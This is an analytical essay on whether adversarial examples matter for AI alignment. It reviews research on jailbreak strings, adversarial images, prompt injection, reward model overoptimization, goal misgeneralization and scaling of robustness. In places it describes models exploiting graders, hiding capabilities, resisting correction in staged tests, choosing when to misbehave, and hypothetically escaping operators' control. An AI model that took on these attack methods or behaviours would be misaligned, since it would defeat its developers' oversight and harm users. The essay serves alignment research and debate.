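The objection is also that misreadings are unlikely to cause the catastrophes alignment researchers describe, which take sustained competence. A system that set out to escape its operators' control would have to judge what they know, conceal its preparations and cope with surprises. If it needed 50 correct judgments in a row and misread one situation in ten, its chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Errors of perception also don't push a system toward any particular goal, so one that mistakes pandas for gibbons is no more inclined to seize power than one that doesn't.

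Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. They write that an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an agent whose abilities fail risks only accidents.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI researchers concede that most adversarial examples found so far look like incompetence, in which a system misunderstands something basic about the world, and that incompetence alone is unlikely to put humanity in grave danger. They also accept that, other things being equal, such failures suggest very powerful AI is further away, though they expect most people's estimates already allow for this.

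The objection is weaker where a system controls something dangerous. A system that runs a chemical plant could cause a disaster without planning to, by misreading a pressure gauge. Under Navaie's definition of alignment, which requires acceptable behavior even in the worst case, that misreading would be an alignment failure. Under the looser definition it would be an accident, and a certificate that covered only the system's goals would still be correct.

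### How a misreading can redirect a competent agent

One reply is that systems learn goals through the same kind of training that teaches them to label inputs, so the goals may be wrong in the same way as the labels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to training on limited data and notes that it can happen even when developers specify the goal perfectly, as they did in CoinRun.

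*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more practical example. Developers train an agent to predict whether code is correct, using only accurate labels. The agent may still learn to predict what a human engineer would say, and the difference shows only on code designed to fool the engineer.

This shows that training can leave a goal undetermined, but not that learned goals have boundaries as irregular as those of an image classifier's labels. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found considerable regularity in how goals generalized. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never pursued, and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276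 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict all its choices:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Under this rule, an agent that prefers crosses to rings by 3 to 1, and rings to diamonds by 2 to 1, must prefer crosses to diamonds by 6 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in the rest. The predictions were correct 89.7% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The agents' training had not required them to be consistent about such pairs.

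That is evidence against the idea that learned goals are arbitrary outside training. But Brown and Young didn't search for objects that would break the pattern, and image classifiers also look orderly until someone searches for exceptions. The features that guide a goal are also hard to guess in advance. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

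For some goals, the correct boundary may be irregular. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives business plans as an example, since a tiny change can sometimes decide whether the business succeeds. If "acceptable plan" has such a boundary, it will be harder for a network to learn than "cat". Another commenter replies that even a complicated boundary exists and could be learned, and blames today's methods for failing to learn it.

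A different reply is that a system can't pursue a goal without recognizing what the goal is about. Davis argues in the same essay that having a concept of the right thing is necessary, though not sufficient, for doing it. If that concept has adversarial examples, then the goal that depends on it has them too.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent both learned a wrong goal and misread an input. The agent collects keys to open chests, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so grabbing every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to value keys too much. Occasionally it mistook the icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had, for more keys, and spent the rest of the game trying to collect them.

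*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether agents that score badly in this game have lost their skills. On levels with at most three reachable chests, an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting them for their own sake. The key counts suggest that the failing agents were still skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal.

Misreadings also matter for agents that set themselves intermediate targets and plan how to reach them. Such an agent may propose a target that doesn't exist or that it can't reach. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that teaching the agent to recognize and reject these targets reduces goal misgeneralization as well as failures of ability.

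Misreadings can cause more than clumsy accidents. Suppose an agent whose job is to delete infected files mistakes a hospital's patient records for them. It is still good at finding and deleting files, so it will delete the records thoroughly, backups included. But a misreading is usually easier to stop than a wrong goal, because an agent with good goals will stop when it learns what the files are, while one whose goal is to destroy the records will carry on. A misreading is therefore most dangerous when the action is quick and irreversible. A misreading can also have a lasting effect if it occurs in a reward model, which scores the behavior of another model during training.

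### Harmlessness under adversarial inputs

Unlike these game-playing agents, chatbots have learned something like a rule against doing harm. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a team led by Carlini tested whether that training holds up against a search for inputs that defeat it. The team counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a particular offensive word or phrase. This is a crude measure of harm, but a program can check it.

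The team first tried two existing methods for searching over text. These succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic answers, depending on the method and where the altered text appeared in the conversation. The better method succeeded 67% to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no such training.

To check whether the searches were too weak, the team tried huge numbers of inputs on GPT-2 to build test cases that it knew had solutions. The better method found a solution in only 11.1% of these cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

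Searching over images gave the opposite result. The team attacked four models that accept images along with text, and succeeded every time with small changes to the pixels. For example, when asked to write a vile letter to a neighbor, one model normally wrote a polite letter, but it wrote an abusive one when the request came with an adversarial image.

It would be odd to call the abusive output a misreading, because the picture gave the model no false information about what the user wanted. It would be just as odd to say that the model wanted to be abusive, because the team could search for a picture that overrode its training and made it produce whatever offensive phrase they had chosen.

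The team conjectured that better searches would do the same with text alone, and about a month later Andy Zou, Carlini and colleagues confirmed it. Their automatic search found strings of text that made Vicuna comply with harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots that the search had not used, just as adversarial images transfer between classifiers.

These results connect the third premise to alignment much more closely than the panda image does, because the behavior that failed is what safety training was meant to secure and what evaluations measure. But the paper says that if advanced models pose an existential risk, an attack that made one "become misaligned even once" would be devastating. This counts a model as misaligned for as long as an input controls its output. Under the looser definition, an answer forced out of a model doesn't show what the model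 is trying to do.

### What carries over from labels to goals

The third premise holds mainly as a claim that misreading an input and learning the wrong goal have a similar structure. In CoinRun, as in image classification, the training data fitted more than one rule, the network learned a rule that its developers didn't intend, and tests from the same source as the training data couldn't reveal it. The CoinRun experiment is better evidence for the premise than a misclassified photograph, because the agent acted competently on the wrong rule.

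The evidence that adversarial examples and wrongly learned goals share a cause is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples fits CoinRun well, since a network will use anything that predicts the reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn than finding a coin. The explanation based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces is less relevant, because the agent fails when someone moves the coin, without searching through thousands of pixel values.

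The remedies also differ. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels removed most of the CoinRun agent's failures, whereas after years of research on adversarial training, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of images under attack. This suggests that some wrong goals are easier to remove than adversarial examples. But 2% was enough because Langosco and colleagues knew exactly what the original training levels left ambiguous, which developers of a general-purpose assistant usually don't know.

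Adversarial examples only resemble deliberate deception. They involve misread inputs, while a system that behaves well because it recognizes a test has read its situation correctly. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, writes that studies have not shown deployed models to have lasting objectives incompatible with human safety or control. In staged tests, though, models have hidden their capabilities and resisted correction, and these tests are directly relevant to deception.

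## Whether anything would lead a deployed system to its failing inputs

A failing input does no harm unless a system receives it, so the premise about deployment holds only if something makes these rare inputs turn up. The cause could be a hostile user, a huge number of uses, a change in circumstances, or an AI system that searches for inputs another model misjudges.

### Users, volume and changed circumstances

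Even people who doubt the wider argument accept that hostile users find failing inputs. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that ChatGPT stayed within OpenAI's intended limits in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever prompter. An attacker can also retry until something works, because a chatbot, unlike a person, usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier attempts. The premise that something would lead a deployed system to its failing inputs is secure for any system open to the public, but much weaker for one that only a few trusted people can use.

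Heavy use exposes failures as rare as one in a million or one in a billion. But for the linear classifier described earlier, a random perturbation had less than a one in 10^166 chance of flipping the label. A billion random trials a day since the beginning of the universe would almost certainly not have flipped it once, so something has to search for a failure that rare.

A change in circumstances can lead a deployed system to its failing inputs without a search or bad luck. The CoinRun agent, for example, began to fail as soon as the coin was moved. Developers can watch for such changes and retrain the system, provided that the failures in the meantime are tolerable.

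The main dispute is over whether AI systems themselves would search out failing inputs, with no hostile person involved.

### Pope's case that training has no opponent

Pope was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end humanity and recommends that alignment researchers think like computer security experts. In security, a defense that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because the attackers adapt. Pope argues that training an AI system to have good values is different because nobody is trying to make the training fail. If a training technique works, the tendencies of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that lowers the error) will not change afterwards in ways that counteract the technique.

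Pope also argues that alignment can't require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make even a very moral person act badly, and nobody concludes that all people are misaligned. In this view, the important question is whether a system steers toward or away from inputs that would make it fail. People try to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles. An AI system that knew it was vulnerable and wanted to keep its values would also take precautions, and Pope expects such a system to be far easier to build than one that no input can corrupt.

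The comparison with people is a good objection to definitions of alignment that require acceptable behavior on every possible input. It is less reassuring about actual systems, because a system has to recognize a danger to steer away from it. People know that torture is dangerous, but a network that labels a panda "gibbon" with high confidence gives no sign that anything is wrong. Vision experiments suggest that people also have weak points they don't notice. Pope's evidence about AI systems is that ChatGPT and GPT-4, when asked, seemed to prefer not to be manipulated into breaking their rules, but a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do.

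Training has no intelligent opponent, but finding a flaw takes very little intelligence. Goodfellow's attack is a single gradient step. FAR AI researchers beat a superhuman Go program with a program that started from random play and was winning decisively after as little as 0.3% of its target's training time. If training rewards a system for high scores from a flawed judge, the system will tend to find the judge's flaws. Pope's remedy is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", which Pope admits is not easy, since developers often don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards.

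### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, worked out the idea of steering away in more detail in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022). Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and who can shape what he cares about. She could raise "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

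At first the two boys act alike. But evaluation-child is looking for the plan his mother would rate highest, and her ratings have flaws. If she has a crush on the gym teacher, she may overrate plans that involve spending time near the gym. If evaluation-child becomes far cleverer than she is, he may discover a strange pattern of marks on a blackboard that would make her give a rating of ten million instead of her usual eight. He would then draw the pattern and stop studying. Value-child has no reason to draw it, because drawing it isn't working hard.

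Evaluation-child suffers from an extreme form of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Suppose many plans are equally good, and their ratings have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated of 1,000 plans will be overrated by about 3.2 points on average, and the top-rated of a million by about 4.9. If all errors were like this, even an enormous search would do limited damage. Adversarial examples are evidence that a learned judge can make much larger errors, and that a search can find them easily.

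Turner argues that an agent with values of its own largely escapes the curse, because its values guide its search for plans and it doesn't search for whatever would excite those values most. An agent that wants to make diamonds, and can think about its own thinking, will predict that some lines of thought would fool it. It avoids those lines of thought because being fooled would lead to fewer diamonds. An agent's values also don't have to be right in every situation. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and starts out somewhere else, he will stay away from the house and try to change.

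The argument explains why an agent wouldn't deliberately attack its own values. But the agent can only avoid failing inputs it knows about, just as the man has to know about the house, and adversarial examples usually surprise everyone. The agent's idea of a diamond may also differ from its developers' and include some lookalike. An agent searching for more efficient ways to make diamonds could then discover the lookalike and consider it a breakthrough, while the developers would see it as exploiting a loophole. A defender of Turner can answer that training rewarded methods that yield real diamonds, so the agent has no special reason to search where the lookalikes are. That is plausible if the agent stays close to familiar methods, but less so if it searches widely.

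Whether training produces something more like evaluation-child or value-child is partly an empirical question. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied it at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), uses a programming example to show why the two are hard to tell apart. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants that style too. The researchers therefore trained models on documents that made them believe the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another.

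Among versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, the later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model toward evaluation-child, but it doesn't show that this happens when developers also train for safety. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes this outcome more likely.

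### How a reward model gets exploited

Developers of language models have dealt with a mild version of the mother's problem for years. Because people can't rate every answer a model gives during training, developers ask them which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. That last step searches for answers that the reward model rates highly, whether or not people would like them.

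Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this search does. Asking people to compare answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score represents what people really want, while a developer would normally see only the proxy score.

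They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own parameters change. To measure how far either method had moved the model's answers from where they started, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence. The gain in gold score was close to

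d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimizing and β how fast exploitation reduces it. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears. The proxy score generally keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

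Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score, and never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the language model might learn to write answers that are far too long.

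Reward model overoptimization closely resembles adversarial examples, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary samples makes large errors on inputs selected for their score. It is also the best evidence that failing inputs can turn up without a hostile user, since ordinary training found them. But the failures were only worse answers, and a large enough drop in quality is easy to notice. Larger reward models and more data both reduced the problem, and a language model five times as large did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. Gao and colleagues caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that are.

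More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. They derived the rule from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. They then tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the fit was very good. The rule implies that a developer should let the language model move away from its starting point only about as far as log M, since moving further risks exploiting the proxy.

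### Helper models and fresh feedback

In the FAR AI essay discussed earlier, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean extend this worry to every "helper", their term for a model that developers use to train or check the main one. Most plans for aligning advanced AI depend on helpers. Gleave and McLean expect helpers to have adversarial examples, as other models do, and so expect the main model to exploit these weaknesses. They rate the risk as high when the helper's score is the training signal, because training then rewards the main model for fooling the helper. They rate it lower when the main model only learns to imitate examples.

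They also rate it lower for tools that only check a finished model, since the model gains nothing in training by fooling them. But the results can still influence training, because a company is unlikely to discard a very expensive model over one failed check and will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose a check catches 95% of misaligned models, and a developer keeps adjusting a model without fixing the underlying problem. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 versions passes. An alignment evaluation is a check of this kind, so repeated use can weaken it even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

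A commenter on the essay replied that training with fresh human feedback tolerates weak reward models, because the reward model only has to be right about the language model's current outputs. If the language model starts to exploit an error, people rate the bad answers in the next round, and the updated reward model no longer makes that error. A less robust reward model then needs more human ratings, but training doesn't suddenly collapse. Gleave and McLean conceded that feedback during training makes the decline more gradual. They doubted that it would be enough, because there might be an enormous number of errors to correct, and years of adversarial training have still left models vulnerable.

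Gao and colleagues estimated that if a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k. Under their assumptions, the peak score is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. They expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with a small language model, again using a large reward model in place of people. After one round, strong optimization drove the true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive under equally strong optimization, at least when they restarted from the original language model each time. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and a little exploitation remained with every method they tried.

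When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead of restarting, the model exploited the reward model again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite fresh feedback. The commenter's reply therefore holds up reasonably well for developers who can go back to an earlier version. Gleave and McLean's side had made a similar suggestion in the thread, to roll the model back after each round of feedback and repeat the training with the corrected reward model.

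The same commenter hoped that methods which train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, would remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they don't. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

In the experiments by Gao's and Wolf's teams, the judge supplying fresh labels was correct by definition, but human judges can be wrong. In one early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More feedback from people who can't see the difference would only reinforce that behavior.

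### Whether alignment needs worst-case guarantees

The commenter's reply also assumes that developers can correct an error after seeing it. Paul Christiano made this assumption precise in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care about the system's average behavior over a long period but not much about any small number of its decisions. Developers can then train on the situations that actually arise. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

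In Christiano's formal version, a system makes T decisions, a single decision can cost at most ρ, and k decisions pass before retraining takes effect. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to about

ρ · k · √T.

The loss per decision then shrinks as the number of decisions grows. If a bad decision costs at most a dollar and retraining takes 1,000 decisions, the total loss over a billion decisions is about $32 million, or roughly three cents each. The formula gives no guarantee if a single decision could be catastrophic. The mathematics behind it covers simpler models than neural networks, and Christiano expects it to extend to them but hasn't proved this. The guarantee also requires a training objective that correctly measures what people want.

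When stakes are low, rare failing inputs matter little, because retraining deals with them as they appear. But low stakes alone don't make a system safe. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps. The high-stakes half of alignment is preventing the few decisions that could each be catastrophic.

Pope claims that a technique that works 99% of the time to produce an AI system with human-compatible values is "very close to a full alignment solution". This would mean that one attempt in a hundred produces a system with bad values, not that every system misbehaves on 1% of inputs. Reaching 99% might well mean that researchers have done most of the work, but whether it is enough for a developer to release a system depends on what happens in the remaining 1% of cases. If 100 developers each used the technique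 once, and their results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one system had bad values, which all its copies would share.

If people could notice the problem and retrain the system, they might accept that risk. Pope grants that a sufficiently catastrophic failure would create the intelligent opponent that training lacks, the misaligned AI. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* compares such a failure with a steam engine's, which breaks the machine and at worst kills the driver. The essay argues that a comparable mistake in the last step toward superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. This argument answers the 99% claim only if the system is powerful enough to do such harm and earlier versions didn't reveal the fault.

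In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) connect this danger to optimization. They accept that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that developers could usually fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even where simple or random behavior would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. The theorem has little bearing on systems whose objectives developers keep correcting with fresh feedback.

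Developers can sometimes keep the stakes low. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that a system doing research for it is safe. One copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report, after which the data center is reset. The company would have to show that the system gives bad answers in only a small share of cases, that continued training keeps that share small, and that the system can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate. Buhl and colleagues think nobody can yet make this argument convincingly.

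The last of those claims depends as much on the deployment as on the model, and on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a disaster would take five specific bad answers, and the system gives bad answers 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of all five is one in ten billion. But a system that chose when to misbehave, as one that recognizes tests might, could give all five and still have an overall error rate below 1%. Resetting the data center helps because it limits how many actions the system can coordinate.

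## Whether larger and more capable models have fewer such failures

Much of the evidence so far comes from systems that are small by today's standards, and the failures may disappear as models get larger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made opposing forecasts about this in 2018, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* revisited them six years later.

Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned. These are inputs that resemble the training data but make the system depart from what its developers intended. Yudkowsky predicted that when people first tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with machine learning, nobody would yet have a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. Yudkowsky also thought more computing power would not remove them, at least not "in bounded in-universe amounts".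 Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and more data to classify every perturbed image correctly than to classify most of them correctly, but thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Neither gave a number for "enough" or "bounded", so scoring the forecasts takes some interpretation. It also matters whether failures become rarer on random inputs, take longer to find by search, or disappear. Failures can be very rare and still easy to find, as they were for the network trained on two spheres.

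### Whether robust networks see what people see

If a network has learned what people mean by "bird", changing its answer should require changing what the picture shows. Davis describes a test of this in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues attacked a handwriting classifier after adversarial training. Its accuracy held up well until the perturbations were about as large as changing every pixel by a seventh of its range. At that size the changes no longer looked like noise. For example, the attack deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Some meaningless speckles remained, and the classifier was still vulnerable to attacks that don't rely on the gradient.

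Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs in ways that changed what people reported seeing, and these photographs show the same tendency in everyday images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that images built against a robustly trained network fool people more easily than images built against an ordinary one. In earlier work, images built against ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Adversarial training therefore makes a network's weak points more like human ones. This result did more than any other to persuade Davis that Christiano might be right.

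In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues searched for small changes to pictures that would make individual neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, respond as if the pictures showed something else. One altered picture of a dog, for example, made neurons respond as if to a pressure gauge. The neurons were about as easy to mislead as the units of an adversarially trained network, and by one measure easier. This weakens the assumption that animal vision has solved a problem that networks haven't. But misleading single neurons doesn't necessarily mislead the monkey, which can pool the signals of many neurons, whereas attacks on classifiers change the final answer.

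Larger vision models may also see more as people do, even without adversarial training. Researchers can test whether a model relies on shape or texture by showing it pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, went by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. This was a record when its developers reported it. One of Davis's readers attributed the result to scale, while another suspected that researchers had adjusted their training methods to do well on this test. The first reader also granted that "adversarial examples definitely still exist" in such models and expected only that they would look less strange.

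The similarity to human vision has so far held mainly near ordinary photographs, which is where Gaziv and colleagues started. When Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise in 2026, even the most robust networks accepted pictures far more varied than natural photographs. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, none of the samples shown looked like anything to a person. The accepted pictures varied in directions that matched those of natural photographs little better than chance. An evaluator who cares about every possible input therefore can't assume that the agreement found near photographs holds elsewhere.

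### What size and data buy an image classifier

Larger vision models make fewer mistakes on damaged or unusual pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested models ranging from ResNet50, with about 25 million parameters, to DINOv2-G, with about a billion. The altered pictures included random noise, masks over part of the image, blur, fog, and drawings in place of photographs. The failure rate was near 50% for ResNet50 and below 15% for DINOv2-G, and across all the models it followed

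failure rate in percent = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters).

Ten times as many parameters thus cut the failure rate by about 13 percentage points. The line was fitted to high failure rates, and extending it gives zero at about 35 billion parameters and impossible negative rates beyond that, so it is not a reason to expect perfection at that size. The study is good evidence that failures become rarer with size, but it provides little evidence about whether they become harder to find, because none of the alterations came from a search aimed at the particular model.

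Bartoldson and colleagues studied size under attack. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million machine-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. For a given quality of picture, the loss under attack followed

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays. For perfect training pictures, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%.

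The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their data. With the same computing power as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that was less than a third of the size and about one percentage point more robust. They used more computing power to reach the 73.71% that led RobustBench's table in 2024.

They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, or 75 years on a million of them. The resulting network would classify pictures only 32 pixels wide. The estimate assumes the training methods of 2024, so a better method could change it a great deal.

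The predicted ceiling of 90% may reflect flaws in the attacked pictures more than limits of the networks. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. If people would get all the other pictures right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attacks had apparently changed them so much that the original label no longer fit. In 39% of these invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

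Altered pictures that a person would also mislabel don't count as adversarial examples here. Excluding these invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human figure to 96.46%, which leaves a gap of about 17 points. The human figure is a weak benchmark because it comes from three raters on the team that built the network. The comparison also favors people, because the attacks targeted the network and nobody searched for changes that would fool the raters.

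For larger photographs, scaling up adversarial training has already made models more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 model with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, and 71% when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. That was more than ten points better than earlier work. This is the kind of progress Christiano expected, though attacks still succeeded on more than a tenth of all the pictures.

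### Language models of different sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether increasing a language model's size alone makes it more robust. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They trained each model to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email, and then added ten tokens to the texts, chosen by a gradient-based search, to make the model misclassify them.

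Whether larger models were harder to fool depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether movie reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the models judged which of two words was longer. Even the smallest models classified most kinds of unaltered text well, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed these differences.

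Size helped more consistently in models with safety training. When Howe and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 chatbots for harmful help, resistance to the attack improved with every step up in size. They think this is because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. When they adversarially trained the text-sorting models, the larger ones did need fewer examples to reach a given robustness, but they needed more computing power. The larger models also often resisted kinds of attack they hadn't trained on.

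Attackers also benefit from more computing power. In every model family, attacks succeeded steadily more often as they used more compute, with no sign of a point where more compute stopped helping. Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. For every model size, the attacker's compute grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew with the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

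The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it. No model in the study had reached that point, and the extrapolation is based on results from classifiers, whose errors are much easier to define than a chatbot's.

Greater capability can also create new weaknesses. Howe and colleagues note that one attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of the model misbehaving, often works better on larger models. A model that is good at learning patterns from examples will learn harmful ones too. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which models pretrained with more computing power tended to do worse on tests of jailbreak resistance.

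### Longer thinking

A developer can also give a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer. Zaremba and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, models from 2024 that reason at length before they reply. The figures are dated because both models are now old, but they were early evidence that more computing power could make a model more robust without adversarial training.

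In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker won if the model answered with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behavior. In others, a second language model wrote an attack, checked whether it worked, and tried again, up to 25 times. In many of these tests, the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as the model thought longer. The same happened when the model browsed a web page containing planted instructions to output a particular word.

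Longer thinking didn't protect the models when the rule was vague. They still complied with some rephrased requests for harmful help however long they thought, because the attacker found wordings that the rules didn't clearly forbid answering. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't close the law's loopholes. Alignment depends on how a model handles loopholes as well as clear rules, since nobody has written down everything developers and users intend. The researchers also devised an attack that makes the model think less, which removes the protection longer thinking gives when the rules are clear.

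Images were a second exception. When an o1 model with vision was given pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and still 39% of the time with the most thinking reported. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reasoning can help a model resist an attack only if the model can still make sense of the altered input. If so, thinking should help most in models that are already somewhat robust.

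The experiment tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The picture contained an insult, and the attack changed each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255 to make the model repeat the insult. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the attack was further from succeeding. In one condition, the prompt told the model not to let text in the picture influence its answer.

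| Adversarial training of the model | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image-reading part only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive, in two stages | 12.4 | 21.1 |

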